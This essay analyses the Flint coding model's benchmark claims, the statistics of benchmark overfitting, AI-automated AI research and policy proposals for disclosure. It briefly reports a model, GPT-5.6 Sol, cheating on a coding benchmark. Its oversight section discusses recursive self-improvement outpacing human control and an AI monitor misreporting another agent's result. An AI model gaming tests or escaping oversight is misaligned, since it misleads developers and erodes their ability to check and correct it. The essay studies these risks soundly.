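IFBench and IFEval make up a third of the headline average, although neither tests coding. A model that scores 12 points higher than another on IFBench and the same on every other benchmark will have an average two points higher.

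Flint's score of 90% on SWE-Bench Pro v2 isn't comparable with scores on the original SWE-Bench Pro, and it doesn't mean that Flint can do 90% of a programmer's work. Scale AI built the original to be harder than Verified, and in June Microsoft AI reported 52.8% for MAI-Thinking-1 on a test it called simply SWE-Bench Pro. Yet Flint 1.1 scored 15 points higher on Pro v2 than on Verified. Version 2 is therefore probably a very different test, perhaps because its makers removed tasks that even correct solutions failed.

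Recursive ran both SWE-Bench tests in a harness called mini-swe-agent and Terminal-Bench in one called Terminus 2. Each attempt could last up to five hours. Few people would wait that long for a laptop to fix a bug, so the scores may be higher than users would get in practice.

### Does Flint lead its class?

A rival's published scores cast doubt on the claim. Ornith (2026) announced Ornith 1.5 in August, two months before Flint. The middle version of Ornith 1.5 is a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, well within Recursive's limit of 50 billion.

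| Model | Type | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornith 1.5 35B | Mixture of experts | 68.5% | 79.0% |
| Flint 1.1 | Mixture of experts | 64.5% | 76.6% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Dense | 51.7% | 76.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Dense | 43.4% | 52.0% |

The Flint figures come from Recursive and the others come from Ornith. According to the model card, version 1.1 is better at agentic coding than the first Flint, so the October model probably scored lower still.

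Chance could explain the gap. If a benchmark has *N* tasks and a model tries each one *k* times, the variance of its score is about

(*V* + *W*/*k*)/*N*.

Here *V* measures how much the model's chance of success differs from task to task, and *W* measures how much results vary by luck between attempts at the same task, on average. More attempts per task shrink only the *W* term. Since *V* + *W* = *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the score, the standard error is at most √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). For Flint 1.1, this upper limit is 1.9 points on SWE-Bench Verified and about 5 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, assuming that version has 89 tasks, as version 2.0 did. Ornith's leads of 2.4 and 4.0 points are therefore not large compared with the uncertainty.

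The two developers may also have used different harnesses and time limits. Recursive may have retested rival models under its own settings and got lower scores, or it may have left Ornith out, since 杨 doesn't list it among the rivals. Either way, the published scores don't establish that Flint leads its class on these two tests, but they support the weaker claim about dense models, at least for Muse Glimmer and Gemma 4.

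The large closed models are well ahead. Ornith lists Claude Opus 4.8, already an older model, at 85.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Flint 1.1 fails 35.5% of attempts, more than twice Opus's 15.0%. *Sol loves to cheat* (jumploops, 2026) describes how a developer reached 94% by having one agent supervise others, then discovered that the underlying model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had begun to cheat. The same post calls this generation of the benchmark saturated, meaning that the best systems now score too high for it to distinguish between them. The benchmark can still distinguish between models of Flint's size.

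### Tests by outsiders

Few outsiders have published tests of Flint. The most useful is from SvelteBench, a public leaderboard that measures how well models write web page components in the Svelte framework. Its test used a 4-bit version of the first Flint, running on a local machine.

Most scores on the leaderboard are multiples of 1/90, so each model probably made 90 attempts. Flint passed 92.2%, or 83 of them. The dense models Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, also in 4-bit versions, each passed 84. This agrees with Recursive's claim that Flint rivals such models, although the difference of one attempt, or 1.1 points, is less than half the standard error of 2.8 points.

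SvelteBench also provides a rare outside measurement of speed. Flint generated 27.6 tokens per second on an unnamed machine, three times as fast as Qwen and almost eight times as fast as Gemma. Flint took about a minute per answer and Qwen took more than nine minutes, partly because Qwen wrote three times as many tokens.

Other results fit Recursive's account less well. Laguna XS.2 passed 86 attempts, three more than Flint, though 杨 counts Laguna among the models Flint beat almost everywhere. On SvelteBench's early December list, a compressed version of Inkling-2-Mini, with 26 billion total and 5 billion active parameters, passed 85. These gaps could also be due to chance.

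SvelteBench is too easy to rank coding agents. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models available, passed 84 attempts, one more than Flint. Inkling-Small, a model with 276 billion total parameters, scored 92.8%, about the same as Flint. But Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) reports that Inkling-Small solved only 0.9% of tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer and much harder benchmark. A model with Flint's SvelteBench score could therefore get almost any score on hard tasks.

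Three days after Flint's release, LLMCheck's *Local LLM Leaderboard for Mac* (2026) gave it 80 out of 100. Flint ranked second of 116 models, one point behind Qwen 3.6-35B-A3B, which belongs to a family that Flint beat on Recursive's tests. The ranking adds little independent evidence, because LLMCheck takes its speeds from published figures, estimates and individual users' reports, and lists Flint's speed as an estimate.

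*Does the code compile?* (Ivanov, 2026) offers a better test of how Flint compares with dense models, although Ivanov hasn't tried Flint on it. Ivanov gave five local models programming tasks in several languages and checked their answers with hidden tests. Qwen 3.8 27B, a dense model, passed 28 of 30 attempts. Two mixture-of-experts models with about 3 billion active parameters, Qwen 3.6-35B-A3B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, passed 17 and 15. If Flint rivals dense models of this size, it should score close to 28.

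Ivanov's first run also shows why one attempt per task isn't enough. In that run, gpt-oss-120b passed all six tasks and looked like the clear winner, but over five runs it passed one of them, a task about running several jobs at once in Go, only once. Its perfect first run had been lucky, and Qwen 3.8 proved more reliable. Ivanov has since expanded the set to 36 tasks. The test software is public, so anyone whose computer has enough memory could test Flint with it.

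### Version 1.1

Josh Tobin, one of Recursive's founders, said that the first Flint thought for too long and made too many tool-call errors in some harnesses. A tool-call error happens when the model outputs an instruction in a form that the harness can't carry out, for example by leaving out a file name. Version 1.1 keeps the pretrained model and replaces the post-training.

Further training can greatly change an existing base model. Cognition built SWE-2 Flash by putting Inkling-Small through an extra stage of training and then reinforcement learning, and the score on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 3.2% to 24.0%.

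Other developers have seen benchmark scores rise while a model became more tiresome to use. Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that reinforcement learning raised their coding model's SWE-Bench Pro score by 11%, but that the model overthought problems and checked its own work too much. Training that rewards only correct results doesn't encourage a model to stop early, and a benchmark with a five-hour limit hardly penalises it for continuing.

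Recursive tested version 1.1 in six set-ups: Claude Code, Codex, Cline, Pi, and mini-swe-agent with two sets of names for the tools' inputs. In each, the model tried 200 tasks once. It solved between 91.0% and 93.5%, with an average of 92.0%. For one set-up, the standard error is

√(0.92 · 0.08/200) ≈ 1.9 percentage points.

The best and worst set-ups differ by 2.5 points, or five tasks. If the model were equally good in all six and the scores were independent, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 4.9 points between best and worst at this standard error. The gap expected from chance is probably smaller than that, because the set-ups seem to share the same tasks, and so the same mix of easy and hard ones. But a gap of 2.5 points is no evidence that Flint 1.1 works better in one harness than in another, though it does make a true gap of ten points unlikely.

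The improvement over the first version is much clearer. The average success rate rose from 81.6% to 92.0%. Even if chance affected all six set-ups in the same way, the standard error of the difference would be only about 3.4 points, less than a third of the 10.4-point gain. In a simulated 4-bit format, closer to what people run on laptops, the average rose from 78.2% to 90.8%.

The tool-call error rate averaged 0.1% and was at most 0.4% in every set-up. If these are shares of all calls, a session with 50 calls has a 5% chance of at least one error at the average rate and an 18% chance at the highest.

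A model can have a low error rate and still use its tools badly. In *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times*, the engineer armincat (2026) describes an experiment at the company Funnel that randomly assigned tasks to GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8. GLM answered each call more than twice as fast but took 14% longer per task, because it made 19 tool calls on average and Claude made 11. In one run, GLM repeated a database query 254 times, and every call succeeded, so Recursive's measure would have counted no errors. The number of calls and the time per solved task would be more useful to users, especially for a model whose main attraction is speed.

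The problem of long thinking also hasn't gone away entirely. The version 1.1 card warns that the model may use up its output allowance on reasoning and never finish its answer.

Recursive doesn't appear to have credited the Eureka Machine with these repairs, and Local Model Watch's summary of the card doesn't mention the system. This matters for the company's larger goal because Socher defines self-improvement as requiring a system to recognise its own shortcomings. A founder described Flint's shortcomings in public, but it is unclear whether a person, the system or user complaints first revealed them.

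### Tuning a model to its tests

If the Eureka Machine's search used scores from Recursive's target benchmarks, or from similar tests, the scores may have risen faster than the model's ability.

To see why, suppose that each candidate's score is the sum of three things:

*S* = *A* + *B* + *E*.

*A* is general coding ability, *B* is how well the candidate happens to suit this particular benchmark, and *E* is luck in this run. A search measures only *S*, and the candidate with the highest *S* that it picks tends to be above average in all three.

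Suppose the system compares 100 candidates whose scores depend on ability, fit to the benchmark and luck, with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 0.5 points. If the three are independent and normally distributed, the winner will on average score 3.8 points above the mean, with 1.7 points from ability, 1.7 from fit to the benchmark and 0.4 from luck. Testing the winner again removes the 0.4 points from luck. The 1.7 points from fit to the benchmark remain however often the team repeats the test, because every run uses the same benchmark. Only a different benchmark would show that the true gain is less than half of the measured lead.

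This can happen without cheating or leaked answers. A model might learn the conventions of one harness, such as its names for commands, or become good at the kinds of bugs that one set of projects contains. People who tune a model by hand run the same risk, but an automated system can compare many more candidates.

Flint's history fits this pattern but doesn't prove it. The first version scored 89.7% on SWE-Bench Pro v2 but made too many errors in some harnesses. Version 1.1 raised that score by only 1.8 points, but raised the average across six set-ups by 10.4. Recursive had run SWE-Bench in a single harness, so the result could not reveal problems in others. The gains could also differ because the tasks differ and because a model that already scores 90% has little room to improve.

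The six-harness test may now have the same weakness. If Recursive used it to guide the new post-training, part of the 10.4-point gain could come from fitting the model to those six harnesses. The version with renamed inputs offers some protection against this. A trial in a seventh harness, chosen by someone outside the company, would be stronger evidence.

### Tests that could reveal it

A held-out test is one that played no part in developing the model. The simplest kind uses tasks created after the model was developed. SWE-rebench reports results on real programming problems month by month, so an evaluator could compare Flint's scores on tasks from before and after its training. For version 1.1, the later tasks would need to be dated after its June 2026 knowledge cutoff, and preferably after its release.

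A lower score on new tasks wouldn't be enough, since the new tasks might just be harder. The evaluator also needs a comparison model:

excess drop = (*F*_old − *F*_new) − (*R*_old − *R*_new),

where *F* is Flint's score and *R* the rival's. If Flint fell from 77% to 45% and the rival from 79% to 52%, the excess drop would be 32 − 27 = 5 points. With only 200 new tasks, a result of this size could easily be chance. The rival may have its own fit to the old benchmark too, in which case the calculation would understate Flint's.

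Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark of ten tasks, such as correcting billing and tax calculations, drawn from companies' private code. There are no published solutions that developers could have trained their models on. The best system, Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, scored 38.8%. However, the 640 attempts cover only ten tasks, so a model that happens to be good at two or three of them could gain a large advantage.

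Harder public benchmarks would also help. Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 six days after Flint's release, so it can't have guided the first version. Cognition compared nine models on FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and DeepSWE 1.1, but didn't include Flint. Some much larger models did badly. Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion total parameters, scored 6.2% on FrontierCode 2.0. A laptop model like Flint might score close to zero, which would be little evidence of whether Recursive had tuned it to easier tests. A benchmark of new tasks about as hard as those in SWE-Bench Verified would suit Flint better.

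Nobody seems to have published a Flint score on any of these tests. SvelteBench isn't among Recursive's listed benchmarks, but it is public and nearly saturated, so Flint's result there isn't conclusive. Version 1.1 scored 66.8% on MCP-Atlas and 66.6% on WideSearch, a test of gathering information from the web. Both tests are additions to October's list, but Recursive chose and ran them, and they mainly test tool use and search, so they are at best a partial substitute for an outside coding test.

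### From a good model to the system behind it

Good scores show that the process as a whole worked, but that process included experienced researchers and ample money as well as the Eureka Machine.

How much a good model should change anyone's mind depends on how likely it would have been otherwise. Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that the system did most of the work and that people did. Suppose also that the chance of a model this good is 60% in the first case and 50% in the second. After seeing the model, the reader should put the probability that the system did most of the work at

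0.6/(0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 55%,

barely more than before. The numbers are invented, but the two chances probably are close, because people at other companies have built comparable models.

Ornith 1.5's developers credit a self-improvement loop in which the model proposes new tasks, writes its own scaffolding for them and learns from its attempts. Ornith scores slightly higher than Flint, but nobody could tell from the scores which model's development relied more on automation.

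## How Flint compares with other measured cases of AI doing AI research

In 2026, several organisations measured AI's contribution to their research directly, by counting tasks or running controlled tests, instead of inferring it from the quality of a finished model.

### How much of the work AI leads

Anthropic estimated in September that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). Huamani and Ortutay write in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that "leading" means Claude can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt", still under human supervision. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

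As with Flint, AI's share of the work at Anthropic depends heavily on how it is measured. Claude writes over 90% of the company's code, according to The Decoder, but AI leads about a quarter of the work.

Even the share of tasks that AI leads doesn't measure how much work it saves people. Turing Post, a newsletter about AI, points out that when experiments are easier to implement, some that used to be impractical become worth trying. Suppose researchers complete 74 tasks a month, and an AI system adds 26 that nobody would have had time for. AI now leads 26% of the tasks, but the researchers are as busy as before. The share also depends on how the work is divided into tasks. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes a new way to track the automation of AI research, named after the US government's database of occupations and their tasks.

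Willison (2026) describes a chart, apparently of OpenAI's spending, in which the daily cost of AI per researcher rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. That figure measures how much researchers use AI, but not what they get for the money.

### Speedruns with little or no human help

Prime Intellect measured how well AI models do research rather than what share of the work they do. In August it published the results of 153 autonomous runs with 18 models on a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun. This version has the same target loss as the one Recursive used, but the score is the number of training steps instead of the training time, and the improvements come from the optimizer and its settings.

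Each agent had eight H200 chips, one opening message and no internet access. It started from a solution that needed 3,290 steps and knew only that a better one existed. The human record was 2,600. To claim an improvement, the agent had to run a fixed program that trained its solution eight times with random numbers it couldn't choose. The average loss had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries.

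| Model | Best result (steps) | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

Prime Intellect started most models at least three times and continued only the most promising run after about a day. Two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps at that point. If results follow a normal distribution, the best of three runs is on average about 40 steps better than a typical run, so the table somewhat overstates the performance of all the models. The ten-step difference between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is too small to be meaningful, but Fable 5's lead of 194 steps is probably real.

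Almost all the models found the same winning ideas, but the better models got more out of them by experimenting more carefully. They repeated tests that had given borderline results and went back to ideas that had failed under an earlier set-up. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that made the result worse separately but improved it together. Recursive's system keeps several lines of research open for the same reason.

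None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that developers would use methods from such a speedrun to train real models, but it considers the speedrun useful for comparing research skills because it gives quick feedback.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports how much people helped in an earlier experiment. Over two weeks in spring, two agents made about 10,000 training runs, and staff intervened around 100 times. Most interventions were only checks on what an agent was doing. In others, staff enforced the rules, steered an agent away from a method it was stuck on, or restarted it. Claude needed restarting because it repeatedly stopped to wait for instructions, and it spent about 22 hours of its first session waiting.

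After one restart, Claude's loop fetched the latest public submissions and found a technique called Contra-Muon, which became part of its best solution. Prime Intellect says that this gave Claude an unfair advantage. A log that listed only "restarted agent" would have left out one of the most useful events in the experiment.

Claude reached 2,930 steps, ahead of the human record of 2,990 at the time, and the other agent, which ran on GPT-5.5, reached 2,950. In August, GPT-5.5 reached only 3,234. It had no internet access, no earlier results to build on, little more than a day and a somewhat stricter test, so the gap can't be attributed to any one cause. But the public submissions probably helped a lot in spring. When Prime Intellect required the agents to propose only new ideas, they couldn't improve the baseline. It would therefore be useful to know what the Eureka Machine could read while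 it worked on Flint.

### Choosing experiments

A speedrun tests many skills at once, including programming. Anthropic tested one skill on its own, choosing the next step in a research session, by comparing models' choices with people's. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) and 64% of the time in April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview).

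This suggests that AI has become good at deciding what to try next on a given problem, but it doesn't test whether AI can choose the problem. According to the same summary, people are still better at judging which problems matter and when an approach is a dead end.

### OpenAI's kernels

The case most like Flint's kernels comes from OpenAI, which used GPT-5.6 Sol to optimise the kernels that run in its products. Turing Post reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also improved a smaller model used for speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and a large model checks them.

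Engineers can measure the gain from such work in speed or cost, as they can with Flint. Turing Post advises them to check whether a faster kernel speeds up the whole system without changing its behaviour. It also notes that faster code does not change a model's learned parameters, so a claim that the model has become more capable needs separate evidence.

OpenAI's example has a direct route from the product back to research, which Flint's lacks. If OpenAI's researchers use models that run on the faster kernels, they can run more AI agents for the same money. Flint's kernels help people who run Flint on a laptop, and they help Recursive's research only if Recursive runs Flint too.

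### What is missing from Flint's account

The measurements differ in what they count, who did the counting and what the human comparison was.

| Case | What it counts | Who measured it | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at Anthropic | Share of research and development that AI led | Anthropic, using its own models' ratings | None; the rest of the work is the remaining share |
| Speedrun, spring | Training steps needed | Prime Intellect | Record of 2,990 steps |
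| Speedrun, August | Training steps needed | Prime Intellect | Record of 2,600 steps |
| Next steps in research sessions | How often the model's choice beat the human's | Anthropic | The choices people made |
| Building Flint | No measure of the system's share or skill | Recursive | None |

Recursive's account of building Flint includes one comparison, in which the system's distillation stage needed nearly half as many training steps as a baseline. Recursive doesn't say whether people designed that baseline or how long they spent on it. The reduction would mean much more if the baseline were a specialist's best method than if someone had put it together in an afternoon.

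Recursive also built Flint only once, so it's unclear how much luck was involved. It could hardly repeat the whole project, but it could repeat a single stage. For instance, it could give the Eureka Machine the same kernel problem five times, with no help after the start, and give an experienced engineer that problem and the same number of hours. The spread of the five results would show how reliable the system is, and comparing them with the engineer's result would show how good it is.

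The missing record of interventions for Flint matters more. Prime Intellect's staff intervened about once per 100 training runs, and others can judge from its public logs what the interventions contributed.

### Did AI do the work without people?

In its primer of 30 November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, which produces more capable AI. AISI calls this recursive self-improvement only when it needs "no human intervention". If people are still involved, AISI calls it AI R&D automation, the growing practice of handing research work to AI.

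The definition requires that AI do the work without people and that the result improve the next round of research. Separating these two conditions is useful because a system can meet one without meeting the other.

Flint does not meet the first condition because, by Recursive's account, a team of people and agents built it. A single stage might still have run without people. For example, someone could have given the Eureka Machine a target for the Mac kernels and come back to a finished program. But AISI's definition covers the whole process of developing AI, so automating one stage would not meet the condition.

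Whether setting the goal counts as intervention is debatable. If it does, even Prime Intellect's August runs fail the first condition, because a person wrote the opening message. Otherwise, those runs come much closer to meeting it than Flint does, though on a far smaller problem. They still fail the second condition, because nothing the agents discovered improved the agents. OpenAI's kernel work comes closer to meeting the second condition, because it improved the systems that AI runs on, but people still directed the research.

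### Does Flint improve the system that made it?

Some definitions emphasize the second condition more. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes an AI system that improves its own design, training or code and then uses the improved version to make further improvements. Under this definition, a system that occasionally gets human help might qualify, but a system that produces one good model and then stays the same doesn't.

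Recursive's plan for a research process that improves with each model would meet the second condition if it worked. But Recursive doesn't appear to have announced that Flint runs inside the Eureka Machine, or published a test of whether Flint improves it. The 16-bit version of Flint did help train the compressed version, but this training only restored ability lost in rounding.

Flint would probably be a poor choice to direct the research, since Recursive warns that it may need more guidance than larger closed models. It could still be useful as a cheap assistant. Prime Intellect suggests that groups of agents could cut costs by having cheaper open models write code or monitor experiments. Flint is weaker than the models that proposed the Eureka Machine's experiments, but if it did the simpler programming, the system might be able to afford more of them.

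Feedback could also happen without Flint. The system might reuse a training method it found while building Flint, or Recursive's engineers might improve the system after seeing where it failed. Either would make the next model easier to build, but the second would be ordinary engineering, since people have always improved their tools between projects.

A controlled test could detect any of these effects. Recursive would run the Eureka Machine on the same problem with the same computing budget, once as it was before Flint and once with Flint and the lessons from building it. It would have to repeat both many times. If its results vary as much as Prime Intellect's did after a day, the standard deviation is about 48 steps, and the difference between two averages of *n* runs has a standard error of

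48 · √(2/*n*).

With 21 runs of each version, the standard error is about 15 steps, so a true improvement of 30 steps would be two standard errors. If each run takes one day on eight chips, all 42 runs would take about 8,000 chip-hours. At $3 per chip-hour, that is around $24,000, plus the cost of the language models, which Recursive could easily afford.

A single improvement wouldn't mean that progress will keep accelerating. Suppose Flint made the research system 10% better, and each later model brought *k* times the gain of the one before. For *k* below one, the gains add up to

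10% · (1 + *k* + *k*² + …) = 10%/(1 − *k*),

ignoring the compounding between them. With *k* = 0.8, the total approaches 50% and then progress from this source stops. With *k* above one, each gain is larger than the last. Recursive's plan needs *k* to stay close to one or above it for many rounds, and one model can't reveal its value.

### Do many small gains add up?

The argument that research automation will speed up AI progress doesn't depend on Flint containing a brilliant idea. Recursive argues that its system's improvements build on one another, and speed gains multiply. If the architecture makes a model 20% faster, a smaller output layer adds 31% and better kernels add 55%, the model becomes about 2.4 times as fast, although no single gain is dramatic. These figures are upper estimates for Flint. Improvements in data, optimizers and training software could combine in the same way to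 make experiments cheaper.

Known ideas can also advance a field a great deal. METR's history of the NanoGPT Speedrun found that the largest gains came from ideas taken directly from elsewhere, so a system that reads widely, keeps testing and combines what works could do much of what human researchers do. According to gentic.news, Anthropic considers it likely that such gains will compound while people still set the direction, and that companies of 100 people could then do the work of more than 10,000. In a March poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had raised their output about fourfold.

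Bottlenecks limit this argument. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s*, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

When AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, the project takes 28% of its original time, a speedup of about 3.6. Even if the AI were infinitely fast, the speedup could not exceed five. This limit, known as Amdahl's law, already affects Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code. Once review is the constraint, a better kernel search contributes little until someone also speeds up the review.

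Others emphasise the difference between improving a score and deciding what to research. Turing Post notes that a model can have considerable freedom in writing a kernel and still need detailed guidance on the research question. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Turing Post warns against confusing this with a system that chooses better questions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly distinguishes research from engineering, such as writing code and setting up infrastructure.

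The details Recursive gives about Flint mostly concern searches with a clear score, for a goal that people probably set. Two other cases also suggest that AI systems are better at this kind of work than at inventing methods. Prime Intellect's agents worked well with known methods but failed when they had to propose new ones, and Owen and Bye tried and failed to get models to invent a competitive training technique.

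But by April 2026, the best model chose a better next step than the human more often than not in Anthropic's research sessions. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether AI will soon choose good research questions too, and about how much progress is possible before it does. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), CSET's report on a July 2025 workshop, found experts divided over how far automation could go. The first view explains how a small team could build a competitive model like Flint so quickly, and the second explains why Flint's success is little evidence of whether the system could direct a research programme.

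### Could such systems outrun human oversight?

AISI warns in its primer that faster AI development could outpace people's ability to measure what new systems can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. It adds that the more of the work AI does, the more each generation of models shapes the next. The Decoder reports that Anthropic describes a scenario of full recursive self-improvement in which rare faults in a model's aims could grow more frequent and less understood with each generation, until people lose control.

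A group that includes OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic and Geoffrey Hinton made a similar argument in a September white paper. Olson reports in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (2026) that they think a year's worth of progress could happen in weeks. They say this is far from certain, because shortages of computing, long training runs, diminishing returns or tasks that are hard to automate could slow the process. Any of these would lower *k* in the calculation above.

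Flint gives little cause for concern here, since much stronger coding models were already in use. The concern applies more to the research system, because its later products could be more capable and staff might check a smaller share of its work. The usual remedy is to have AI monitor AI, but the monitor can make mistakes, as one did in Prime Intellect's spring experiment. A monitoring agent built on Claude reported the rival agent's best result as 3,027 steps, when that agent already had a run at 2,949. The monitor had ignored the run because the rival hadn't saved it to the shared code repository, yet it counted unsaved runs elsewhere in the same answer. Staff noticed the error only because they looked at the data themselves.

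That mistake was harmless, but a similar one in a safety check might not be. A small team with thousands of experiments can't read every log, so it has to sample them and decide which results need a closer look. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that progress has outpaced several practices for overseeing the most capable systems, and that risks now appear during development as well as after release.

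### What developers could disclose

Little of this work is public. Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, described an October report as a rare look inside companies' efforts to build self-improving AI. AISI's primer discusses what evidence would help governments and the public track this work, and others have made specific proposals.

Anthropic suggests measuring how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing between uses. It also plans to host independent evaluators with access similar to that of its internal risk teams. The white paper that Olson covers calls for mandatory incident reports, independent evaluators and ways to pause certain work. Five days after Flint's release, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the advocacy group Americans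 for Responsible Innovation wants the US to require firms to disclose AI's role in building new models.

Applied to Flint, these proposals would ask for the following:

| Information | What Recursive has published about Flint |
|---|---|
| AI's share of the research | "Nearly every part" had some help from the system; no share |
| Oversight of the agents | No description of who reviewed the system's work or when it needed approval |
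| Division of computing | No figures for the system's experiments, failed runs or final training |
| Incidents | No report of any, and no statement that there were none |
| Independent evaluation | Outsiders can test the model; no outside review of the research process |

The computing figures would be especially informative and easy to produce. If Recursive spent ten chip-hours on automated experiments for every chip-hour of final training, Flint's improvements took a very large search to find. If the ratio was one to ten, the system found them with relatively little computing, and a larger search might find more.

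Recursive has a fair reason to withhold some of this, because detailed logs would help competitors copy its methods. But it could publish totals, such as the number of experiments and interventions, without revealing those methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't currently make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can verify or disprove. An auditor could check a claim such as "the system ran 5,000 experiments and staff intervened 60 times" against the logs, but would have trouble proving or disproving that the system "helped develop nearly every part".

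It is less clear whether disclosure rules should apply to a company like Recursive. Flint is a small model, so a rule that covers only the largest training runs would probably miss it. A rule based on how much of the research is automated would be more likely to cover it, but would need an agreed way to measure that share. Such a rule could also burden university groups that let an agent tune a tiny model overnight. A threshold that combined the share of research automated with the total computing used for research could exempt those groups and still cover a company that uses a large automated system to build small models.
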